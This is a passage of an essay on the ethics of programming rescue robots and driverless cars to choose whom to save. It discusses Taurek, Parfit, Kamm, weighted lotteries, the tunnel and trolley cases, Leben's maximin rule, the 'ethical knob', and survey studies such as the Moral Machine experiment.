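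Taurek argues that if David owned the medicine that could save either him or five others, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks another owner could also take David's side and give it to him, which would mean that nobody has a general duty to save the five. His other argument is about loss. If someone says that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose his own life, and that loss is no greater because four others die too. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because their values add up, but he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose.

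In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that the permission to favour oneself belongs only to the person who would bear the loss. David may keep the medicine because he would die without it. A stranger would lose nothing by giving it up, so the stranger cannot rely on David's permission. This reply is especially strong for a rescue robot, which has nothing of its own at stake in either room.

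On adding up losses, Parfit observes that a person can sensibly judge fifty headaches in her own life to be worse than one migraine. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, even though nobody feels all of it. He concludes by appealing to equal respect: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Parfit shows that it makes sense to add up different people's losses, but this does not settle what equal respect requires. Someone could agree that five deaths involve more loss than one and still think it unfair to give David no chance.

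### The extra person as a tie-breaker

Scanlon and another philosopher, Frances Kamm, argue for saving the larger group without adding up its members' losses. Ann's claim balances Ben's, so a coin toss is acceptable when each is alone. If Carol is in Ben's room and the robot still tosses a coin, it does exactly what it would have done without her. She can object that it has given her life no weight. Her claim should break the tie between Ann's and Ben's.

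Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, rejects this reasoning. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, considers Michael Otsuka's objection that Carol's claim tips the balance only when combined with Ben's. That looks very much like adding claims together, which the argument was meant to avoid. A defender of Taurek could also reply that the coin toss does take account of Carol, since it gives her the same 50% chance as everyone else. If her presence has to change the procedure, the robot could raise her room's chance of being saved to two in three. Her complaint would then be a reason to reject the coin toss but not to save her room every time.

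A program that used tie-breaking would also need a rule for which benefits can break a tie. In one of Kamm's cases, two people face death, and saving one of them would also allow the rescuer to cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think a sore throat should not determine who lives. If any extra benefit could break a tie, the program would save the person whose rescue also allows the sore throat to be cured, and it would save Ben because there was a laptop in his room. Voorhoeve's test of relevance could exclude both benefits, but the programmers would have to specify the point at which a benefit becomes relevant.

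### Lotteries weighted by group size

A weighted lottery gives each group a chance of rescue in proportion to its size. If five people are in one room and one is in another, the robot could draw one of the six names at random and go to that person's room. The five then have a 5/6 chance of rescue and the single person has a 1/6 chance. Each person adds equally to their group's chance, and everyone has some chance of being saved.

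The table compares the rules, assuming that the robot always succeeds once it has chosen. The last column gives the chance of survival for someone who knows she will be one of the six, but not which one.

| Rule | Chance for the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved | Chance before anyone knows their place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 100% | 0% | 5 | 83% |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 4.33 | 72% |
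| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 | 50% |

The 72% is the sum of two probabilities. She has a 5/6 chance of being in the larger group, which the lottery saves 5/6 of the time, and a 1/6 chance of being alone, in which case it saves her 1/6 of the time. The total is 25/36 + 1/36, or 26/36.

Anyone who did not know where she would be, and wanted to survive, would therefore choose to save the greater number. Taurek accepts a version of this reasoning. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people at the south end. He allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the captain does not own the ship and the islanders all have an equal claim on it. They could have agreed in advance to save as many as possible, since this gave each of them the best chance.

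A publicly funded rescue robot is much more like that ship than like a private supply of medicine, and its designer has to write the policy before any emergency. So even a designer who agrees with Taurek about David could program the robot to save the greater number, because Taurek's argument against counting people in a single private choice doesn't rule out counting them in a public policy.

The agreement breaks down if people already know which group they will be in. If most of the islanders live in the north, the policy gives the southerners little for their money. Taurek thinks they might insist on an equal share of the benefits, a lower contribution or other compensation. The same issue arises with a rescue drone that serves a town and one remote farm, because the drone will go to the town first in any emergency that affects both. A weighted lottery would give the family on the farm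 a small chance of being helped first, but a second drone would be better.

### Unequal chances of success

A rule that favours saving the larger number must also account for the chance that each rescue will succeed. The natural extension is to compare the expected numbers saved, as in Thoma's rescue-centre example. If the robot has a 10% chance of saving five people together and a 90% chance of saving one, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, so it tries to save the one person.

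Equal chances are much harder to provide here. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of saving Ann if it goes to her and a 30% chance of saving Ben if it goes to him. A coin toss gives Ann a 45% chance of survival and Ben 15%. To equalise their chances, the robot has to go to Ben three times out of four, which gives each of them a 22.5% chance. It then saves 0.45 people on average, half as many as if it always went to Ann.

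A designer who wants to save more people but also treat them fairly could have the robot save the greater expected number, and draw lots only when the difference is within the error of its estimates. The draw would then sacrifice few lives in expectation. A draw may also be justified when the numbers are large and nearly equal. With 201 people in one building and 200 in another, always saving the larger group gives 200 people no chance of rescue in order to save one more person.

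### Whether anyone can check a draw

When a robot's rule is to save the greater number, an investigator can use its recorded counts and estimates to work out what it should have done. The counts may be wrong, since a camera can miss a child behind a sofa, but the camera images will show whether that happened.

A random choice is harder to check. If the robot tosses a coin, goes to Ben, and Ann dies, the result is consistent with a fair toss, a biased one or a fault. An investigator would need about 200 tosses for a good chance of telling a fair coin from one that comes up heads 60% of the time, and a fleet might take decades to face that many evenly balanced emergencies. Weighted lotteries are even harder to test this way, because the odds change with the size of the groups.

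The investigator can check the draw itself if the designer prepares for it. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The operator could leave a sealed copy of the seed with a regulator before the robot goes into service. After an accident, the regulator would rerun the draw with the recorded group sizes and check whether the robot went to the room the draw selected. The program must also fix beforehand which room counts as heads, perhaps the one further north, because otherwise it could make a fair draw and then choose which room the result refers to.

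The noise that broke the symmetry in Winfield's experiment would fail this check. In many runs it determined the choice between the stand-ins, but nobody knew the odds or could repeat the draw.

### An aircraft that has to land somewhere

The harms at stake may also differ in kind. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its software ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. It lists which of these harms each landing site would involve, then selects the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles.

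In Dennis and Fisher's scenario, the aircraft's possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. Landing in the empty field breaks no principle. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines risks damaging property, and landing in the last field harms people. They ran a model checker over every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

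Choosing the least bad plan, rather than prohibiting bad ones, always leaves the aircraft with somewhere to land. If only the road and the occupied field are left, separate bans on damaging property and harming people rule out both, and the aircraft cannot stay up until a better site appears.

However, the ranking does not always single out one place. The road and the field with power lines break the same principle, so they tie, even though Dennis and Fisher note that the field also puts objects on the ground at risk, possibly including other aircraft. Two occupied fields would also tie, even if one had one person in it and the other had fifty. The ranking compares only kinds of harm, so the designer still has to add a rule for numbers and probabilities within each kind.

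The order is also open to dispute. Damage to the aircraft ranks as worse than damage to property, so the aircraft would wreck a barn to save its wing. The barn's owner has no reason to be happy with that, even if the aircraft's owner is.

### What the robot's operator owes the people it did not save

On Taurek's view, the owner of a private supply of medicine who saves a friend violates nobody's rights and owes the others no further justification. The Coast Guard captain does owe a justification to the people he leaves behind, because they had an equal claim on the ship. He can cite the policy that they and everyone else agreed to in advance, at least in theory.

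The operator of a public rescue robot is in the captain's position. Since the agreement is imaginary, the operator ought to publish the rule before anyone needs rescuing and give people a chance to object. If the robot does not reach someone, the operator has a duty afterwards to tell that person's family what the robot detected, what it predicted and how it applied the rule. If the robot drew lots, the family should also be able to have the draw checked.

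The robot still has a duty to the second person after it sets off for the first. It can call for other help on the way, and it should go back if there is time. Winfield's robot saved both stand-ins in three runs by going back for the second. If the operator's records show that the same people repeatedly come second, like the family on the farm, the operator owes them a share of the next robot or some of their money back.

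## Passenger or pedestrian: the answers that have been defended

Unlike a rescue robot, which has no prior tie to anyone it might save, a driverless car already carries one of the people at risk, and that person may own it. Jason Millar, a philosopher who teaches robot ethics, sets out the tunnel case in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A car on a single-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child runs across and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

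Other versions vary the number of passengers and pedestrians. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, imagines a car that is about to hit a heavy obstacle and can escape only by driving onto the pavement. The car might be carrying five passengers with one pedestrian in the way, or one passenger with five pedestrians.

These versions also differ in who is in danger at the start. The child at the tunnel is already in the car's path, and the passenger is safe unless the car swerves. In the obstacle case, the passengers are already in danger, and swerving would endanger the pedestrians. Fault can vary too, since the pedestrian may have ignored a red light or the owner may have neglected the brakes.

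All these cases descend from the trolley problem. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) retells the philosopher Philippa Foot's original pair of examples. The driver of a trolley with failed brakes can let it kill five workmen or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, and the problem is to explain the difference.

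The trolley driver makes one decision on the spot and knows what is on each track, whereas a car's designer sets a general policy in advance and under uncertainty. In the tunnel case, the passenger has also bought the car or paid for the ride, which may give her a special claim on its maker, or a special responsibility for the danger the car creates.

### Least total harm

When outcomes are uncertain, deciding the tunnel case means comparing probabilities. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) gives an example in which staying on course has a 90% chance of killing someone outside the car, and swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger. A car that minimises expected deaths would swerve. Over a thousand such emergencies, about 500 people would die instead of 900.

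Under this policy, everyone's life counts equally. It also suits anyone who doesn't know whether she will be the passenger or the pedestrian. With an equal chance of being either, she has a 75% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 55% chance if it stays on course.

However, minimising harm can require a car to hit somebody deliberately. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If a driverless car brakes, the skid will kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die but the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and concludes that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. Another explanation is that the car would be using the motorcyclist as a means, since hitting him deflects the skid. Neither explanation helps with the tunnel case, where the car itself will kill someone either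 way and neither death is a means to saving the other person. So the example counts against minimising harm as a general rule, but it gives no reason to stay on course in the tunnel case.

Minimising harm can also penalise people for being careful. In a case that Nyholm credits to Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the crash would have a 30% chance of killing the rider with the helmet and a 60% chance of killing the other (invented figures), a car that minimises harm would hit the one with the helmet. A designer could reply that this would discourage people from wearing helmets, so a policy that really minimised harm would not do it. But even if nobody changed their habits, the careful rider would still bear a risk that the other rider's carelessness had shifted onto her.

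### The person inside and the person outside

In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and active safety, argued that a car should save whoever it can save with certainty. Nyholm reports that people took him to mean the car's occupants, which caused an outcry, and that von Hugo then said his remarks had appeared out of context and the company had not decided what its cars should do.

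The argument has some merit. The outcome for a belted passenger is easier to predict than the outcome for a pedestrian, who might jump back, and a swerve to save the pedestrian could hit someone else. But expected harm already reflects this uncertainty. If the car estimates a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian by going straight and a 50% chance of killing the passenger by swerving, favouring the passenger because of the uncertainty would count it twice.

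*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) interprets the Mercedes policy as a limit of zero on avoidable deaths inside the car, counting only deaths that an action is guaranteed to cause. Under this definition, the limit would almost never apply, because hardly any crash is certain to kill. If the limit also covered risks of death, the car would run over five people to spare its passenger a 1% chance of dying. The paper also points out that if a fleet followed the policy as a group, one Mercedes might sacrifice its passenger to save two people in another.

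A better argument for protecting the passenger is that it may save more lives overall. Nyholm notes that a utilitarian, who wants the best total result, might recommend it if people would otherwise refuse to give up their ordinary cars. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year with human drivers. It would have 100 if every car were driverless and minimised harm, and 110 if every car protected its passengers instead. If half the country accepted the harm-minimising cars, there would be 550 deaths. The passenger-protecting cars would result in fewer deaths if at least 51% of people accepted them.

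That conclusion depends on driverless cars being much safer, and on buyers caring how the cars behave in rare emergencies. If people would buy either kind of car, the argument fails. It also leaves open what the passenger is owed. Carmakers may have a special obligation to their customers, but such duties have limits. A bodyguard, for example, may not pull a bystander into the line of fire to protect her client.

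The opposite policy protects the pedestrian, because people who introduce a danger should bear it. Someone on foot is hardly a threat to anyone. The passenger has chosen to travel in a machine that weighs more than a tonne and, unlike the pedestrian, she benefits from the journey.

This is persuasive when the passenger is an adult who chose to drive through a busy street, but much less persuasive when she is a six-year-old on the way to school, or when a falling rock caused the emergency. As an absolute rule, it would also require the car to kill five passengers to save one man who had stepped into the road on a dare. The argument better supports giving a pedestrian's death some extra weight. If it counted for one and a half passenger deaths, the car would swerve in the example with the 90% and 50% risks. It would not swerve if staying on course had a 20% chance of killing the pedestrian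 and swerving had a 50% chance of killing the passenger.

### Staying in lane, fault and chance

A designer could instead have the car brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a driverless car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He argues this even assuming that the trolley driver should steer towards the one workman, and he bases his argument on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed.

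Staying in lane and braking is most attractive as a policy when the car would otherwise swerve onto the pavement. People there rely on cars staying on the road and can do little to protect themselves from one that doesn't. Staying in lane also limits the damage from mistakes. If the car has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, braking will usually delay the passenger by a few seconds, but swerving into a wall could kill the passenger needlessly. Tyres also have limited grip, so a car that steers hard cannot brake as hard.

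A car programmed to stay on course will sometimes kill more people than it needs to. A human driver might say that he merely failed to intervene, but Contissa and colleagues argue that a programmer can't say this, because deciding in advance that the car will stay on course is as deliberate as deciding that it will swerve. They conclude that if a car must kill either several pedestrians or one passer-by, with no risk to its passenger, it should kill the passer-by.

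That rules out any defence of staying in lane that depends on the difference between acting and omitting to act, but not one based on what road users may rely on. A designer could deliberately decide that people on the pavement are entitled to rely on cars staying off it. The tunnel is a harder case for the policy, because the only other person at risk is the passenger. The designer has to decide whether the passenger is one of the "others" whom a swerve must not endanger, or whether travelling in the car makes her position different.

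*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* offers another way to avoid choosing victims. It rejects both personal settings and a single mandatory one, and argues that cars should have no ethics setting. But a car without one still has to brake or swerve, so whoever writes the ordinary driving code needs a reason to prefer one manoeuvre to another.

Some people would have the car favour whoever kept the traffic rules. Suppose one cyclist rides through a red light, and the car can miss him only by hitting another who has stopped. It seems unfair to hit the second cyclist because the first was reckless. That may be only because the reckless cyclist can't expect the car to transfer the danger he created to someone who had nothing to do with it, and it needn't mean that he deserves to be hit.

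As a general policy, favouring the rule-keeper can be grossly disproportionate. The usual penalty for crossing carelessly is a small fine, and the child at the tunnel is too young to be blamed. The car would also have to determine in a fraction of a second who had the green light and whether somebody had been pushed. Fault is therefore better suited to choosing between options with roughly equal expected harm than to overriding a large difference in harm.

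Choosing at random seems as fair here as in a rescue where the claims are equal, but when the risks differ, it leads to more expected deaths than choosing the lower risk. In the example with the 90% and 50% risks, tossing a coin leads to 0.7 expected deaths, compared with 0.5 if the car always swerves. A random choice also ignores fault and who introduced the danger. Contissa and colleagues suggest it as one possibility for exact ties, where it doesn't increase expected deaths.

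### Raising the lowest chance of survival

The philosopher Derek Leben looks for a rule that the passenger and the pedestrian could both accept. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), he borrows a test from John Rawls, who asked what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their place in society from them. In Leben's version, people don't know whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. Like Rawls, he holds that self-interested people would then choose maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person fares best.

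Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. The last column adds the expected number of deaths.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on course | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
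| Swerve into the wall | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

The car compares the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action where it is higher. So it brakes, and almost three more people die on average than if it had swerved. If hitting the pedestrians left them a 1% chance of survival and hitting the wall left the passenger 5%, the car would swerve. The choice then depends on a difference of four percentage points, and a car could hardly estimate survival that precisely.

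To break ties, Leben has the car set aside the tied figures, compare the next lowest, and choose at random if the actions still tie. The choice can depend on whether the car sets aside every tied figure or only one from each side. Suppose it must hit either one pedestrian or five, and anyone it hits has a 5% chance of survival while everyone else has 99%. If it removes every 5% figure, only 99% figures remain on both sides, so it chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting five. If it removes one 5% figure from each side, the next lowest is 99% for hitting one person and 5% for hitting five, so it hits the one.

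Keeling rejects Leben's rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). According to Nyholm, he argues that Leben has misinterpreted Rawls and that it would not be rational to choose maximin in advance. An extreme example shows the trouble. Option A gives one person a 1% chance of survival and ten others 99%. Option B gives all eleven 2%. Maximin picks B, because 2% is higher than 1%. The expected number of deaths is

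A: 0.99 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.09
B: 11 × 0.98 = 10.78.

Choosing B over A raises one person's chance of survival by one percentage point and takes ten people from almost certain survival to almost certain death. Behind the veil, someone who is equally likely to be any of the eleven has about a 90% chance of surviving under A and 2% under B, so she will choose A if she wants to live. Maximin would still favor B with a million others instead of ten, because it gives lexical priority to whoever is worst off.

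According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that the veil has to be thick. People who knew almost nothing about themselves might well choose cautiously. But the designer knows that ten of the eleven people have the same prospects. This information favours nobody in particular, so hiding it from the people behind the veil doesn't make their agreement any fairer, and it deprives them of the fact that matters most to their survival.

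He also replies that any rule will have counterintuitive results somewhere if a machine follows it consistently. That is probably true, but some results are much worse than others. Another worry is that the rule rewards people for being poorly protected, since the passenger in the blog's example is spared only because the wall is slightly deadlier for her. This seems less serious, because crash dilemmas are rare and a passenger who went without a seat belt to be spared in one would be worse off in every other accident.

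*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes a rule that avoids the worst of these results. The car must minimise the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's risk below an acceptable limit. With a limit of 5%, option B fails because it exposes the others to a 98% risk of death, and option A passes. The rule would also make the car swerve in the blog's example, since braking exposes three pedestrians besides the worst-off one to a 95% risk. But the designer has to defend the chosen limit and say what the car should do when every option exceeds it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead combines maximin with principles of total risk and equality.

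### Letting the owner choose

Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no correct answer that a designer could apply to everyone. He argues that it is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and in medicine such decisions belong to the patient. A doctor may not impose chemotherapy on someone who refuses it. Millar calls the equivalent in engineering "paternalism by design". An elderly driver might always choose to hit the wall to save a child, while others might prefer never to swerve. He thinks the car should ask only about choices serious enough to need consent.

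Contissa and colleagues describe an "ethical knob" for making this choice. Its altruistic setting always saves other people, its egoistic setting always saves the passenger, and its impartial setting minimises deaths. If the passenger is not at risk, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

A continuous version turns the knob into a trade-off rate. Let x be the weight of the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and 1 − x the weight of the other person's. If p is the chance that swerving kills the passenger, and q is the chance that staying on course kills the other person, the car swerves if

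x × p < (1 − x) × q.

With x at 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the other person's. In the example with the 90% and 50% risks, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that score is lower. If staying on course has only a 70% chance of killing the other person, its score falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. When more people are involved, each score is multiplied by the number at risk. With x at 0.99, the car would kill someone for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death.

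The comparison with medicine fails because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas an owner who chooses the egoistic setting risks the life of the child, who has not consented. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, has called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose theirs on racist grounds.

Nyholm suggests a middle way, in which all cars must stay within certain limits but owners may choose to be more altruistic than others expect. An elderly driver could then give up some of her own protection, but not the child's. Millar's argument from consent supports this, but it wouldn't justify giving up the protection of a friend in the back seat, so the car would need to detect any other passengers. Nyholm adds that giving owners some choice might make it easier to hold them responsible for the results.

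### If every owner chooses self-protection

If owners can choose their cars' settings, they may all pick selfish ones, even though they would prefer that nobody had them. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller call this a prisoner's dilemma and want one mandatory setting for all cars.

Suppose a million people each own a car and also walk places. Every year, 100 of the cars are in an emergency where they must kill either their only passenger or two pedestrians. The table shows one owner's yearly risk of dying in such an emergency.

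| Her car | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 100 in a million | 300 in a million |
| Protects its passenger | almost 0 | 200 in a million |

Setting her car to protect her lowers her risk by 100 in a million, whatever the others do. But if everybody chooses that setting, each person's risk is 200 in a million, twice what it would be if all the cars minimised harm. Requiring every car to minimise harm makes all of them safer, and each of them can accept the requirement for selfish reasons.

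This works only if self-protection kills more people than it saves. In the tunnel it doesn't, because one person dies either way. If all 100 emergencies were like the tunnel, 100 people would die each year whichever policy the cars followed.

The prisoner's dilemma argument also requires people to spend time both as passengers and as pedestrians. A woman who goes everywhere by car would run no risk in these emergencies if every car protected its passenger, but a risk of 100 in a million if every car minimised harm, so she has no selfish reason to accept the mandate. A man who walks everywhere does have a selfish reason to want it, but that is simply because it lowers his own risk, which can be explained without the prisoner's dilemma.

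The argument assumes that owners would choose selfishly, which surveys of car buyers give some reason to believe. It also assumes that people would keep using the cars once the setting is mandatory. Contissa and colleagues warn that many might refuse, and if they went back to driving themselves, the extra crashes could easily outweigh the lives saved.

Nyholm objects to basing the rule on self-interest, and makes the same objection to Leben. He argues that after a crash, people will want to know whether a moral value or principle directly justified what the car did. His objection to this justification seems right. A pedestrian's family would find little justification in the fact that a policy had been in most car owners' interests. But a harm-minimising rule can also be based on the equal value of the lives at stake, so the rule may be defensible even if the argument from self-interest fails.

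### Whether such cases teach anything

Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids are sceptical about relying heavily on trolley cases. The cases leave out most of what matters on a real road, including who is responsible, and their outcomes are known for certain. Nyholm and Smids think that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known facts. Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the dilemmas will arise, because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, and one going too fast to avoid the crash is unlikely to have enough control to choose who gets hurt.

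Keeling answers that a case can be informative even if it never happens. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law describes many real gases fairly well. A simplified case can likewise show that some feature of an action matters morally. For example, the case of a surgeon who kills one patient to save five refutes the claim that only the amount of harm matters.

On risk, Keeling replies that a car cannot calculate expected value until somebody has decided what is valuable. Trolley cases help with that decision, and a separate rule deals with the probabilities.

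The two jobs are not easy to separate, however. Suppose one policy exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, while another will certainly kill one person whose name the designer knows. The expected number of deaths is the same, but many people would object more to the second policy. Keeling could count its unfairness as part of the outcome, since he defines outcomes very broadly. But the designer can't learn how much weight to give the unfairness from a case in which everyone's fate is certain.

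Himmelreich's other objections concern engineering and politics. The engineering objection is that trolley cases suggest explicit rules, whereas much of the software in driverless cars learns from examples. Keeling accepts that this is decisive against programming a car with a rule such as Leben's. Leben's rule also assumes that the car has information about how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Keeling thinks the cases should instead help people work out what makes a car's behaviour right or wrong. Engineers could then use the answer when they design and test the software, even if the software never applies it directly.

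Himmelreich also argues that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise more than the right answer. Keeling agrees that the public has to find the policy acceptable, but denies that this is enough. Even if most people accepted a policy of running over the poor to save the rich, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

Both sides can agree that the choice between passenger and pedestrian also arises in ordinary driving. As Goodall points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), driving at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with perfect sensors, and the car must continually decide how to allocate it. When the car overtakes a cyclist, giving him more room moves the passenger closer to oncoming traffic. If the software also used the knob's weights for ordinary driving, a car whose owner had set the knob at 0.6 would pass every cyclist a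 little more closely than an impartial car would.

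## What people say the car should do

Psychologists have asked millions of people whom a driverless car should protect, usually by describing a crash in which someone is certain to die.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy attention check, typically a tenth of the sample.

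In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how the cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85.

Ten lives against one is very different from the tunnel case. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, and only 23% of respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval was strong when the sacrifice would save five or more. If we treat these answers as settings for the ethical knob, most respondents would give the passenger's life a weight between 0.5, where it equals one pedestrian's life, and about 0.83, where it equals five.

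People were much less keen to own such a car. When respondents imagined a relative travelling with them, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. Another sample divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in the respondent's own.

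A law would not solve this, according to the last two surveys. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate its software and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

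We can't tell from these ratings how many buyers would really refuse. Respondents gave them while imagining a crash in which the car would certainly kill them, and in some versions their child too. Almost anyone would hesitate to buy a car while picturing that. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they surveyed people's opinions at the start of a new debate, and that those opinions may change.

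### Forty million choices

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected far more answers by turning the questions into an online game. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Each decision concerned a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Players saw drawings of what would happen if the car stayed on course and if it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred.

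A session had 13 dilemmas. The software generated one entirely at random and built the other twelve around six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each:

- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or overweight people
- people of higher or lower social status

It filled the two groups with one to five characters each, from a cast of 20 that included a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. It also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over the rest.

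The younger group's chance of being spared was an estimated 49 percentage points higher than the older group's, so players saved the younger group about three times in four. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with saving people over pets and saving more lives over fewer. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest of the nine, ahead of only the 6-point preference for staying on course.

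The design accounts for some of this gap. Dilemmas about age always set younger people against older ones, never two groups of similar age. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. The effect of the number of lives would stay the same, and the other effects would grow. Age would still count for about 25 points.

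The players were volunteers. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. As a check, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects held for every attribute except the choice between passengers and pedestrians. So the result most relevant to the tunnel case is one of the weakest and also the least secure. Reweighting also assumes, for example, that the older women who played the game think like the older women who didn't, which nobody has shown.

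Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preferences for saving the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Players in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving people over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people.

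Some differences correlate with national conditions. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players in more unequal countries favoured higher-status characters more. But the preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three clusters, so a company that sells one car worldwide would find little cultural disagreement about the tunnel case in these data.

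### Declining to choose between people

A player who thought the car should ignore gender couldn't say so directly and could only try to ignore it across all her answers. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Half had to say which group the car should kill, and the others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally.

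Among those forced to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% picked it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the third option sounded kinder because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The preference for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still preferred equal treatment for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

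The reply also contains new data. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine players could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians. It was not equality for age, for the number of lives or for obeying the law. On status, players contradicted themselves: their choices in the game favoured executives over homeless people, but their sliders said to treat them alike. (Each slider started where the player's own choices implied, which may have kept some players from moving it all the way to the middle.)

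The two teams disagree about age, and about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat young and old equally. On the choice between passengers and pedestrians the teams agree, since equal treatment was the most common answer in both sets of data when respondents could choose it.

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. But treating people equally in this way doesn't determine whether a car at the tunnel should swerve, so the car needs a second rule. It could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving in successive emergencies, or always stay on course.

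Paulo and colleagues offered respondents each of these rules as a third option, in dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Respondents again mainly preferred impartiality, and the impartial rule they found most attractive was staying on course. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed people would favor a random choice. The result is more consistent with the Moral Machine than it seems. Players there gave little weight to staying on course when age and numbers also differed, but once people set personal characteristics aside and the numbers are equal, they have little else to base the choice on.

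### Risk, and the seat one imagines

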